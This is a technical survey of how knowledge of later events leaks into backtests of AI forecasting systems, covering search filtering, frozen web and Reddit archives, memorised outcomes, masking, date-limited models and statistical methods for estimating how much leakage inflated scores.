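Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater built the AIA Forecaster, which scored about as well as superforecasters in a backtest on ForecastBench questions. They tried to measure how much of that performance came from leaks. They blocked some pages that often contained later information, such as Wikipedia articles about chess players and histories of share prices. Then they had an AI judge examine 4,411 search results for signs of knowledge from after the date limit.

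The judge flagged 236 results, or 5.35%. The researchers checked 502 results by hand. Of the 81 flagged results in this sample, 16 contained a leak and the other 65 were false alarms. Nine of the 421 results that the judge had passed also contained a leak, so the judge had caught 16 of the 25 leaks in the sample.

Alur and colleagues applied these rates to all 4,411 results. They estimated that 47 of the flagged results were real leaks and that the judge had missed another 26, for a total of 73 leaks, or about 1.65% of the results.

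This estimate is probably too low. Flagged results made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only about 5% of the full set, so the sample exaggerates the share of leaks that the judge catches. If unflagged results in the full set leaked at the same rate as in the sample (9 in 421), the judge missed about 89 leaks rather than 26, and the total would be about 3%.

The researchers also tested whether the leaks had changed the score. They used a simpler version of the system that lacked the final review and statistical correction and had a Brier score of 0.1159. Removing every flagged response gave a score of 0.1161. In a harsher test, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five flags, which gave 0.1166. The leaks that the judge flagged made very little difference, but neither test measures the effect of leaks the judge missed.

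The amount of leakage also depended on the language model. When Alur and colleagues tried gpt-oss-120b in place of their usual model, it got a Brier score of 0.1076 on 1,610 prediction-market forecasts, better than the 0.1195 of the next-best model. They rejected the result after finding that 17.09% of its searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the test.

Search is useful to forecasters. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it (lower is better) on 64 market questions that had not resolved when it answered. The sample is small, but later news could not have caused the difference.

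A newer forecaster, described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), combines several protections. It uses a search engine's date filter, and a language model then screens the results for leaks. Its data tools return nothing from after the as-of date, and it can't open the websites that settle the questions. A second language model still found later information in 1.5% of the search results that passed the screening.

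Even a rate this low can affect many questions, because a forecaster reads several search results for each. If it read 20 results per question and the leaks were spread at random, about 26% of questions would have at least one leak. The share would be lower if the leaks were concentrated on a few questions.

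## Replacing live search with a stored copy of the past

A frozen archive is a collection of web pages or posts saved before the questions resolved. The forecaster searches this collection instead of the live web, so it can't read updates publishers added later. El Lahib and colleagues recommend testing on such archives unless developers find stronger safeguards for live search.

### Storing pages and answering searches

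FutureSearch built an archive of web pages for a series of backtests called Bench to the Future. FutureSearch collects the pages when it asks a question, before anyone knows the answer. Its *Backtesting with LLMs* reports that each question typically has 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses, mostly news, with some government filings, datasets and analysts' reports.

The forecaster reaches these pages through a search system called RetroSearch. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works for a related set of research tasks. To collect the pages, the software searches for background on a subject, uses the results to write more specific searches, and repeats this several times before downloading what it finds. For a question about a central bank, it might start with recent rate decisions and go on to inflation figures and officials' speeches. Bosse and colleagues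 avoided using an AI agent for this step because it might collect the pages that similar agents would later look for, giving those agents an advantage in the test.

During the test, RetroSearch sends the forecaster's query to live Google search. It looks for a stored copy of each result, first in the archive and then in Common Crawl, a free public collection of web pages, and removes any result without one. A language model then writes new excerpts from the stored text, because Google's own excerpts could contain later news.

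If nobody stored a page, it is missing from the results and the forecaster can't tell that it existed. Suppose a developer runs the central-bank question in October 2026, and eight of Google's first ten results are articles about the March decision. The forecaster sees only the other two, and may need several more queries to find what a person searching on February 1 would have found at once. This probably gets worse as an archive ages and newer pages fill Google's results.

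RetroSearch also keeps Google's ordering of the surviving results, which can reflect later events. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge this possible leak but did nothing to prevent it, because they assumed the effect was minimal. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* points out that the same query can also return different results from one run to the next, even though the pages themselves are frozen.

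### How Bench to the Future compares with live research

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first edition in June 2025. FutureSearch puts its size at about 150 questions in *Backtesting with LLMs* but at 299 in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026). That paper also describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions about the last three months of 2025 and an average of about 10,100 stored pages per question. The third edition has 2,386 questions with as-of dates in late April and May 2026.

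Wildman and colleagues report that forecasting with the archive gave results comparable to forecasting with the live internet on questions that were still open. An AI system had researched the second edition's questions on the live web while they were open, and had saved summaries of what it found. Liptay and colleagues gave these summaries to four models, and separately had the same models search the archive themselves. The table shows the models' Brier scores (lower is better).

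| Model | Searching the archive | Reading summaries from the live web |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Liptay and colleagues take the archive's good results as support for their method. But a model that runs its own searches can follow up on what it reads, unlike a model given a fixed summary, so the archive could do well here even if it lacked important pages. Any leak through Google's ranking would also have helped the models that searched the archive.

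Bosse and colleagues compared the two more directly, though on research tasks rather than forecasts. Their 89 tasks included finding a reliable statistic and tracing a claim to its original source. Eleven models did the tasks with the live web and again with the archive, all within two months, so the web had little time to change. The models averaged 0.39 with the live web and 0.35 with the archive (higher is better), and nine of the eleven did worse with the archive. The rankings were broadly similar, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to a tie for first. A missing page may matter less in forecasting, where other pages often contain similar evidence.

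FutureSearch has also used the archive to develop its own forecasting bot. When it published *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), the bot ranked first of 163 in a live Metaculus tournament, so at least some of the improvements FutureSearch made using past questions seem to have carried over to new ones. The ranking doesn't show whether a bot would score the same in a live test as it does on the archive.

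### Hindcast's archive of Reddit posts

Ye and colleagues built their Hindcast benchmark using monthly copies of 20 Reddit forums from January 2024 to January 2026. They removed posts and comments with few votes or words, which left about 220,000 posts and 18 million comments. All questions use the same archive, so the team did not have to guess which pages a forecaster would need for each one.

The questions come from Polymarket, a prediction market. Each question's as-of date is the day before its market closed or January 31, 2026, whichever is earlier. A small language model ranks the stored posts by how closely their meaning matches the forecaster's query. The database returns only posts written before the as-of date, and applies the same rule when the forecaster opens a comment thread or looks up an author's earlier posts.

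Although Ye and colleagues collected each market's price from the as-of date for comparison, their results tables don't include the market's score.

They tested nine small and medium-sized models on 216 questions, with and without the archive, and ran each test five times. The archive improved the average Brier score of eight models. The best result came from Qwen3-32B, whose score fell from 0.234 to 0.179. The score of a small model based on DeepSeek-R1 got worse, rising from 0.256 to 0.318.

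Searching the Reddit archive improved forecasts on sports and awards questions but worsened them on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs did not, and models without the archive usually guessed that they wouldn't. Models that searched it found posts from excited fans and gave the songs higher probabilities.

The choice of questions makes the overall benefit hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues started with 3,427 resolved markets and had a language model search the archive for evidence on each side. They kept only markets where Reddit posts strongly supported the correct answer, then balanced the yes and no answers. Like PROPHET's selection, this tends to remove surprising outcomes, so the archive would probably help less on questions chosen without looking at the outcome.

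The as-of date could also leak some answers, because it depends on when the market closed, not when the event happened. If a market stayed open for a few days after a match, Reddit posts from before the as-of date could include the result. Ye and colleagues report no check for this, and write that in sports and awards an agent with the right thread "can read the answer back". But when they moved the as-of date back to a quarter of the way through each market's life, the scores of the two models they tested barely changed. If many late posts had contained the answer, those scores should have got noticeably worse.

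### Two archives built from news

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) stored a million articles from 60 news sources and excluded everything published in the month before a question resolved. Newspapers sometimes report an event late, so an article from before the supposed resolution date could already contain the answer. To guard against this, they used an AI model with web search to find the earliest date on which each test question could have resolved.

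Software picks the five passages closest in meaning to the question, each a few hundred words long, and puts them in every model's prompt, so their forecasters don't search. These passages improved accuracy by 9 to 18%, even without the final month of news. This design tests how well a model reasons from given evidence, but it can't show how well the model finds evidence. Articles from Reuters, the Associated Press and some other major outlets are also missing because those outlets don't let Common Crawl copy them.

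FABench, the benchmark from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, lets forecasters search a much larger archive. It contains about 20 million news pages that Common Crawl captured before July 1, 2026, and 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood just before that date. The search engine ranks pages by matching words and calculates word frequencies only from the stored text, so later events can't affect the order.

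### What has been measured and what is assumed

The four designs all keep later text out of the archive, but their developers have tested much less of what happens after that.

| Design | Contents fixed before resolution | Ranking free of later knowledge | Coverage good enough for a strong agent | Agreement with live scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench to the Future | Yes | No; developers assume the effect is small | Tested only on research tasks | Indirect evidence |
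| Hindcast | Yes, but the result may already be public | Mostly, though later votes may affect which posts remain | Not tested; questions chosen to suit the archive | Not measured |
| Chandak and colleagues | Yes, with a one-month gap | Mostly; a recent language model does the ranking | Not measured | Not measured |
| FABench's news archive | Yes | Yes | Compared with screened live search | Not measured |

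FABench gives the best evidence on coverage. Eight models answered 287 questions under four conditions: no research, the archive alone, live search that another model screened for later news, and both together. The archive alone improved every model's Brier Index (higher is better) by 0.2 to 5.0 points. Screened live search beat the archive for all eight models, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Adding live search to the archive made no statistically clear difference for any model.

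Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most from using live search instead of the archive, and they also read the most pages. This is consistent with the archive having too few pages and so limiting models that search well. But reading more live pages also makes a model more likely to find a leak that the screening missed, so better coverage may not explain the whole gain.

The archive was weakest on technology, health and culture. On these subjects, it improved the average score by about 1.7 to 3.5 points, compared with 4.0 to 6.3 when models could also use live search. The developers suggest the important information was often on the websites of companies and regulators, which a news archive may not include. In an earlier run with 232 questions and fewer searches allowed, two of three models scored slightly worse with the archive than with no research.

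When a forecaster gets a question wrong, it is hard to tell whether the archive caused the error. Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 89 of them the model favoured the wrong answer every time. The archive may have lacked the decisive page, the model may have reasoned badly, or the outcome may have been unlikely.

### Fast, repeatable tests that expire

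The main advantage of an archive is that a developer can change one part of a forecaster and retest it on the same questions and pages. According to FutureSearch, a full run of the third edition, which then had 1,907 questions, took hours and cost about $2,000. The company used it to compare its own software for running models with software from the models' developers. GPT-5.5's Brier-type score improved by 0.009 with its developer's software, while Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at a comparable setting. In a live tournament, the questions and news would have changed between tests, and a difference this small would have been very hard to detect.

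A team that repeatedly tests and adjusts its system on one set of questions may end up with changes that work only on that set. FutureSearch acknowledges this risk and uses live tournaments as its final check.

An archive also stops being a fair test when developers train newer models on text from the period it covers. The second edition of Bench to the Future asks about events from October to December 2025. By April 2026, Liptay and colleagues had found that Claude Opus 4.7, with a training cutoff in January, appeared to be using information from after the as-of date. The third edition already includes Claude Opus 5, whose stated cutoff falls in the same month as some of the questions. FutureSearch found no sign that this model had learned the outcomes in training, but warns that more recent background knowledge may have helped it search.

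An expired archive can still be used with an older model to compare search tools or prompts. To test new models, developers need newer questions and newer pages. For Bench to the Future, they must collect pages for each new set of questions before those questions resolve. FABench can create a set afterwards, because Common Crawl keeps collecting news regardless of which questions have been written. Hindcast can add new markets, but its archive stops in January 2026. Unless its developers add later months, a model forecasting a market that closes in September would have to use Reddit posts at least seven months old.

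## Outcomes already stored in the model

A frozen archive controls what a forecaster reads during a backtest, but the model may already know the outcome from its training text.

### How training text carries an outcome

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training text well. In the central-bank example, the later article about mortgage rates could influence a forecast through these parameters.

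*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) distinguishes information in the prompt from information in the model's parameters. A forecast without leakage would come from parameters trained only on text from before the as-of date. A backtest uses parameters trained on text up to the training cutoff, so the forecast can leak later news even if the prompt contains none. For example, a model trained before the 2008 financial crisis might describe a 2007 article about housing as optimistic, while one trained afterwards might call it negative.

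They also measured how much GPT-4o remembered by asking it for the value of an economic statistic on a given date. Its average error for unemployment rates was 0.03 percentage points from 1990 to September 2023 and 0.26 points for the months after its October 2023 cutoff.

Models recall some statistics and periods less reliably than others. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled US unemployment and inflation since 1990 precisely but missed many of the quarterly swings in economic growth. For most of the statistics they tested, its errors roughly doubled over the year before its cutoff, possibly because books and academic papers about a period appear months or years later. Answers to questions that resolved shortly before the cutoff may therefore leak less, although a famous event can get heavy coverage within days.

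### Why a stated cutoff is no guarantee

Developers publish a training cutoff to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable. Paleka and colleagues point out that this date may describe only the main stage of training. Developers later adjust the model using people's preferences between possible answers, and this data can contain news from after the cutoff. Crane and colleagues also consider this possible, while Lopez-Lira and colleagues see no evidence that the later stage extends a model's knowledge.

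Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when US President Joe Biden met China's leader Xi Jinping in 2023. The model answered that there was no public record of a meeting. They then changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's question, to say that the model's cutoff was November 2023. This time it gave the correct date and city, November 15 in San Francisco.

The two governments did not announce the meeting until November 8, so the answer suggests that the model had learned information from after its official cutoff. But Paleka and colleagues say they can't confirm this. In October the press was already discussing a November visit, and the model could have guessed the most likely date. Its first answer still shows that asking a model what it knows is a poor way to check its cutoff.

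System prompts can also add recent facts. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude website reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had become president on January 20, 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Researchers who test a model through a chat website may therefore give it news from after its cutoff without realising it.

The model's release date is a safer limit than its training cutoff. Developers rarely change the parameters of a released version, so those parameters are unlikely to contain anything that happened after release. Later information can still reach the model, mainly through an updated system prompt.

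However, using the release date leaves fewer questions. Suppose a model has a stated cutoff of January 31, 2026, is released on June 30, and is backtested on October 31. Counting from the stated cutoff leaves nine months of usable questions, adding a three-month buffer leaves six, and counting from the release date leaves four.

Paleka and colleagues base the length of their recommended buffer on the uncertain GPT-4o example. The leak after a stated cutoff is probably small, because recall is already weaker for events just before the cutoff. A buffer is therefore reasonable for comparing drafts of a system, but claiming that AI has matched expert forecasters requires the stricter limit.

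The as-of date should also fall after the chosen limit. If a question has an as-of date of January 1 and resolves in July, a model trained on text through March has three months of news from after the as-of date, even though that text can't include the outcome.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Developers who want to use older questions often tell the model to ignore everything after the as-of date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, of which 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' stated cutoffs and 276 after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, models that obeyed should have scored about the same on both.

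The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two groups. The remaining gap averaged 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. It was 0.010 on business questions and 0.111 on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events such as elections are harder for models to ignore.

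To check whether the newer questions were harder, they looked at early forecasts by Metaculus users, who scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. But unlike the users, a model that obeyed the instruction had to forecast from January 2023. It had to predict about two years ahead or more for the newer questions and less than a year and a half ahead for the older ones. The longer gap alone would probably have made it do worse on the newer questions.

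Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, whose stated cutoff is September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. This is good evidence that DeepSeek was using knowledge it had been told to ignore, though it comes from only one pair of models. DeepSeek's cutoff is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as both December 2024 and January 2025.

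Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal such leaks. An AI judge found no reference to later events in over 98% of the explanations the models wrote under the instruction, yet the gap in scores remained.

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on facts the models had already shown they knew. One task used about 300 unpredictable events, such as disasters, from 2007 to 2022. The researchers told the model to imagine it was a week, a month or a year before the event and not to use later information, then asked for the event's exact date. The table shows how often each model gave the correct date anyway.

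| Model | One week before | One month before | One year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

Asking Gemini to check its answer and try again reduced its rates to 20.0%, 7.1% and 3.8%. But no method worked well on every task. When the models had to list notable research papers published before a certain date, at least 38% of answers leaked under every prompt.

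A model can also avoid repeating a stored outcome without making a genuine forecast. In another task, Liu and colleagues asked for share prices a year ahead and counted a forecast as a leak if it was within 3% of the actual price. An explicit instruction to ignore later information cut GPT-4o's leakage rate from 87% to 7%. But the average difference between its forecasts and those of human analysts rose from about $72 to $491, so at least some of its new answers were very unrealistic.

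These models date from 2024, and better prompts may help newer ones. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports improvements from prompts that have the model recall relevant knowledge before answering. The gains were largest on questions where the later event affected the answer only indirectly, and much of the leakage in forecasting is likely to be indirect too.

### Changing the date and nothing else

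In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) found a way to check whether a model obeys such an instruction without knowing what it would forecast if it did. They gave models the current US interest rate, economic growth and inflation, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One prompt gave the real date of the figures, such as May 15, 2005, while the other gave the same figures but claimed the date was February 15, 2030. Both prompts told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 15, 2002.

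A model that obeyed would have no information about 2005 or 2030 beyond the figures, so its forecasts for the two dates should be about the same. Eliseev and Seleznev repeated the test for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025 and collected 100 forecasts for each prompt. All three models they tested, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed on interest rates, inflation and growth. The differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. With figures from November 2008, for example, the models gave lower forecasts under the real date because they usually treated the figures as the start of a recession.

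Failing the test does not prove that a model used the outcome. Some of Kimi-K2's answers for November 2008 mentioned interest-rate cuts and financial stress from before that month. This broke the instruction to stop at November 2005, but a real forecaster in November 2008 would have known this too. A model may also react to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by comparing different future dates, and most differences were much smaller than those between real and fake dates.

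Passing would not prove that a model's forecasts were free of later knowledge either, because the model might use that knowledge in the same way under both dates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue more generally that a model's answers alone cannot show what it would have forecast without later knowledge. A correct answer may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one may be a real forecasting error or an imitation of a forecaster who lacks the information. The same applies to a model trained to forget, since the training may only have kept the information out of its answers.

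The proof assumes nothing about how the model behaves. With extra assumptions, researchers can still estimate the average leak by comparing scores before and after the cutoff.

### First estimates mixed with later revisions

A model told to ignore information published after a certain date may be unable to separate it from earlier information. US government statisticians publish a first estimate of GDP growth soon after each quarter and often revise it later. Crane and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first estimates from 1980 to 2019 and compared its answers with both sets of published figures. Its answers best matched a weighted average of 66% first estimate and 34% revised figure.

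If the first estimate was 2% and the revised figure was 3%, such a blend would give about 2.3%. A forecaster at the time would have known only the 2%. Crane and colleagues suggest that the model mixes the figures because much of its training text doesn't make clear when it was written or which estimate it refers to.

The prompt in that test let the model use all the information it had. Crane and colleagues also ran a version in which they told the model to ignore later information, and checked whether its answer for one quarter depended on unexpected growth in the next. They found no relationship in the simplest analysis but a clear one after accounting for recent growth and professional forecasts, which they call preliminary evidence of leakage. Putting the figures available on the as-of date in the prompt may reduce the problem, but the model could still draw on later outcomes from its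 training data.

### Why hiding names is not enough

Some researchers remove names and dates from a text so that the model can't connect it with what it remembers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this on chief executives' opening statements on earnings calls. In one statement from the furniture company Ethan Allen, they replaced the names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders. The remaining text mentioned design centres, a retail division and production delays. GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year, 2018.

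It also identified every masked statement from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and more than 85% of those from each of seven large technology companies. These companies are unusually famous, so the rates would probably be lower for most other companies.

Masking methods differ widely in how well they hide a company's identity. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) compared two methods on similar transcripts. GPT-4o-mini identified 67% of the companies after one method and 9% after a more thorough one that used a language model to rewrite the text. Stronger masking can also remove information that a forecaster needs, so a poor score may reflect the missing details rather than a lack of skill.

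A model can recognise a company without remembering what happened to it. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models read masked news and picked the right company from four candidates in 62% to 74% of cases. Guessing based on how much news each company usually gets would have been right 28% of the time. The paper notes that this does not test whether the models remembered the companies' share returns.

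Masking can improve forecasts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model predicted share prices better from headlines with the company names removed, even for the period its training covered. The model's general associations with the companies apparently hurt its predictions more than its knowledge of later events helped them.

Masking seems to work better on market data than on text. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for AI traders, hides share names and dates. Attempts to identify both together succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. But most forecasting questions are about a particular country, person or company. If a developer removes the name from a question about whether a certain president will resign, the forecaster can no longer use most of the relevant evidence.

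### Models trained only on older text

The most direct solution is to train a model from scratch on text written before the as-of date. For example, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoGPT-Instruct, which includes a version trained only on text available up to 1999. The developers applied the same cutoff when they taught it to follow instructions, so that stage could not add newer facts. Researchers can test this version on more than two decades of later events.

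This protection depends on dating the text correctly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model that was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 but still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", which came from scanned copies of the books. The phrase contains no information about Victorian events, but a modern introduction or footnote could.

The main drawback of training only on text from before a cutoff date is that the resulting models are less capable. Developers have to assemble a new collection of text and train a new model for each cutoff, and they have less text to use. The models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) have up to 4 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). In common-sense reasoning and language comprehension, they come close to Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, two small models trained without a date limit.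 LLaMA-7B came out in 2023, and both are far weaker than the models developers now use for forecasting.

A date-limited model can therefore give a clean test of its own ability, but not of a leading model's. It can also help researchers measure leakage. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared models trained only on earlier text with newer versions also trained on text from the test period. It used each model's interpretation of news headlines to choose shares in a simulated trading test. With one family of models, the average return was 0.283% for the date-limited versions and 0.330% for the version with later knowledge. A family of weaker models showed no such advantage, so a test on a weaker model may miss a leak that would help a stronger one.

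### Leakage while a forecaster is learning

Developers can also cause leakage when they train a forecaster on resolved questions. The model makes a forecast, and the training software compares it with the outcome and adjusts the model's parameters. Each adjustment can teach the model something about what happened as well as how to forecast.

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that first trains on who won an election and then on who won the party primaries before it. The election winner must have won a primary, so the model can answer the second question from memory. Training then rewards it for remembering instead of forecasting.

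Sorting the questions by resolution date prevents this but shortens how far ahead the model learns to forecast. Suppose one question opened in January 2025 and resolved in December. By the time the model reaches it, it has already trained on outcomes up to November, so it trains to forecast one month ahead rather than eleven. If the developer sorts by opening date instead, the model learns the December outcome before it reaches questions that opened in February.

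A developer could avoid both problems by collecting forecasts on all the questions before adjusting the model. But this works for only one round, because the model may have memorised the outcomes after the first adjustments. Paleka and colleagues would like a training method that penalises memorisation but don't offer one.

Training on resolved questions moves a model's effective cutoff to the date of the latest outcome it learned from, so the final test's as-of dates also have to fall after that date. If the last training question resolved in June 2026, the answer to a test question with an as-of date in May could leak, even if that question never appeared in training and the original model's cutoff was years earlier.

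## Estimating how much leakage raised a score

To check whether a model learned outcomes in training, researchers usually compare its scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. If it did much better on the older questions, they conclude that it remembered some of the answers. Zhang and Stadie found that models can fail this check without having seen any answers. They also worked out what a researcher needs to know to estimate the size of a leak.

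### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, applied the usual form of the check to Manifold questions. All 11 models with questions on both sides of their cutoffs were right more often on the older ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Large models also had a smaller advantage over small ones on newer questions. When Douven averaged the forecasts within each group, the five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the ten large ones. The difference fell to 8.9% on 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff.

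Douven attributes these results to outcomes in the training data, but more up-to-date background information on the older questions could also have contributed. Training data that runs to August 2025 covers more of the events leading up to a July 2025 decision than to a February 2026 one, even if it doesn't include the July decision itself. Having outcomes in the training data should also make forecasts more extreme, but only two of the 11 models gave significantly more extreme forecasts on the older questions.

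Zhang and Stadie ran the check on questions where there should have been nothing to remember. They took five leading models and, for each one, kept only ForecastBench market questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff. They then measured how far each forecast f beat the crowd price c, given the outcome o:

Score = (c − o)² − (f − o)²

They split each model's questions at the median resolution date. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The usual check would have flagged all four for leakage. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017, which was not significant.

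MiniMax-M3 had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered only March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to questions from those months, every gap fell to between 0.001 and 0.017. This is weak support for their view that the stated cutoffs were accurate, because a model trained on outcomes from 2025 would also have lost its advantage once the 2025 questions were removed. Still, for undisclosed training data to explain the pattern, four models from three companies would all have to have been trained on data from after their stated cutoffs.

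Zhang and Stadie's explanation is recency, meaning that a model's legitimate knowledge varies with how far a question is from the training cutoff. Older results from Dai and colleagues fit this. GPT-3.5, with a cutoff of September 2021, answered 59.4% of their true-or-false questions correctly for 2022, 57.1% for 2023 and 56.1% for 2024. Its accuracy kept falling even though it could not have learned any of those outcomes in training. Other models' accuracy also declined when Dai and colleagues supplied news articles. The questions may have become harder too, but that would distort the before-and-after check in the same way.

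The check can also miss material that a model has seen. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs than on questions from older papers. But when they were asked to fill in words blanked out of the papers' abstracts, models were usually less accurate on the newer papers. The models had probably seen many of the older papers, but this didn't show in their scores on the rewritten questions.

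Seeing a paper may not have helped with the rewritten questions, in which case scores on those questions were not inflated. But rewording also changed the gap in accuracy between events before and after a model's cutoff on multiple-choice questions about dated news events from Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 7.6 points lower after its cutoff with the original wording and 5.0 points lower with the new wording. For GPT-4, rewording changed the gap from 1.0 point lower after the cutoff to 2.8 points higher.

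### Why scores alone cannot settle the question

Let g be the time from the training cutoff to a question's resolution, so g is negative for questions that resolved before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie write the model's average Brier score at g as

m(g) = m₀(g) − L(g)

where m₀(g) is the average score of its honest forecasts and L(g) is the improvement from leakage. After the cutoff L(g) is zero, so the researcher can observe m₀(g) directly. Before the cutoff the researcher sees only m(g), and many pairs of m₀(g) and L(g) give the same result.

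Zhang and Stadie want to estimate B, the average of L(g) over the questions that resolved before the cutoff. They prove that the forecasts, outcomes, dates and crowd prices are compatible with every value of B from 0 to 1 minus the average observed score. Suppose the model scored an average of 0.15 on these questions. Without leaked information, it might also have scored 0.15, making B 0, or it might have scored 0.22, making B 0.07. B could be as high as 0.85. Testing more questions would measure the average score more precisely but would not narrow the range of possible values for B.

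The upper limit is high because the theorem assumes nothing about how good the honest forecasts were. A researcher who assumes they were at least as good as always answering 50% can lower the limit to 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. But that assumption comes from outside the test, and it still leaves a wide range.

The theorem also explains why equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage. If the older questions were harder, forecasts made without leakage might have scored 0.25 on them and 0.20 on the newer ones. Leakage that lowered the score on the older questions by 0.05 would make both scores 0.20.

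### How much a leak gains on one question

Zhang and Stadie assume that a leak moves the forecast part of the way from the honest forecast h to the outcome o. If w is the share of the distance it moves, the new forecast is

f = (1 − w)h + wo

The remaining error is f − o = (1 − w)(h − o). If b = (h − o)² is the honest forecast's Brier score, the new Brier score is (1 − w)²b, so the leak gains

b − (1 − w)²b = b·w(2 − w)

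Suppose a model would have forecast 0.4 without the leak, the question resolved yes, and the leak moved the forecast halfway to the truth. The forecast becomes 0.7 and the Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09. This improvement of 0.27 is three quarters of the 0.36 the model would have gained by recalling the answer perfectly. Moving 30% of the way gives 51% of the largest possible gain. Because the Brier score squares the error, the first part of the move towards the truth lowers the score the most.

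The gain from leakage also depends on how wrong the model's forecast would have been without it. If the model would have given 0.9 to an event that happened, remembering the outcome perfectly improves its score by only 0.01. If it would have given 0.1, the improvement is 0.81. Leakage therefore matters most for surprising outcomes that the training text covered well, and the percentage of leaked questions is a poor measure of its effect. If a model remembers the answers to 5% of a test, its average score improves by 0.002 when its forecasts on those questions would otherwise have scored 0.04, and by 0.032 when they would have scored 0.64.

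The formula leaves out misleading leaks. In the central-bank example, the training text might include a mid-March article that wrongly predicted a rate cut, which would push the forecast away from the truth. Zhang and Stadie's estimates therefore measure the net effect of helpful and misleading leaks.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

A researcher who knows a model's cutoff date can look for a sudden change in error on that date. Without leakage, error should change gradually, because the model has nearly the same background knowledge for a question that resolves the day before the cutoff as for one that resolves the day after. But it could have learned the outcome of only the earlier question during training.

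The researcher keeps only questions that resolved near the cutoff, for example within 90 days of it. They estimate the average error immediately before and after the cutoff, then subtract the earlier error from the later one. If the error jumps from 0.15 to 0.19, leakage improved scores on questions near the cutoff by about 0.04. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity.

The method fails if something else changes on the same date, such as the benchmark adding a source of harder questions. To check for this, researchers can repeat the calculation at dates when no model had a cutoff, where the jump should be about zero. They can also vary the number of days included and move the assumed cutoff by a month. With few questions, they may have to compare plain averages on each side of the cutoff, as Zhang and Stadie did with real forecasts. Gradual changes in error that leakage did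 not cause then also affect the result.

The jump can also understate leakage. A model may recall events just before the cutoff poorly if much of the coverage appeared later, and some events that resolve just after the cutoff, such as an election with decisive polls, are nearly settled before it. Both effects bring the scores before and after the cutoff closer together, so a small jump is poor evidence that the model did not remember outcomes from a year before the cutoff.

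### Comparing with a clean model

Another model can show how much honest performance changed over the same period. It must be clean, meaning that its own cutoff came before any of the questions resolved. The researcher scores both models on the same questions and adjusts for differences in difficulty between the two periods. This example uses invented Brier scores:

| | Before the tested model's cutoff | After it | Change |
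|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Clean model | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

The clean model got worse by 0.03 without losing any remembered answers. If the tested model's forecasts made without leaked information got worse by the same amount, the other 0.03 of its change came from leakage. This method is called difference-in-differences.

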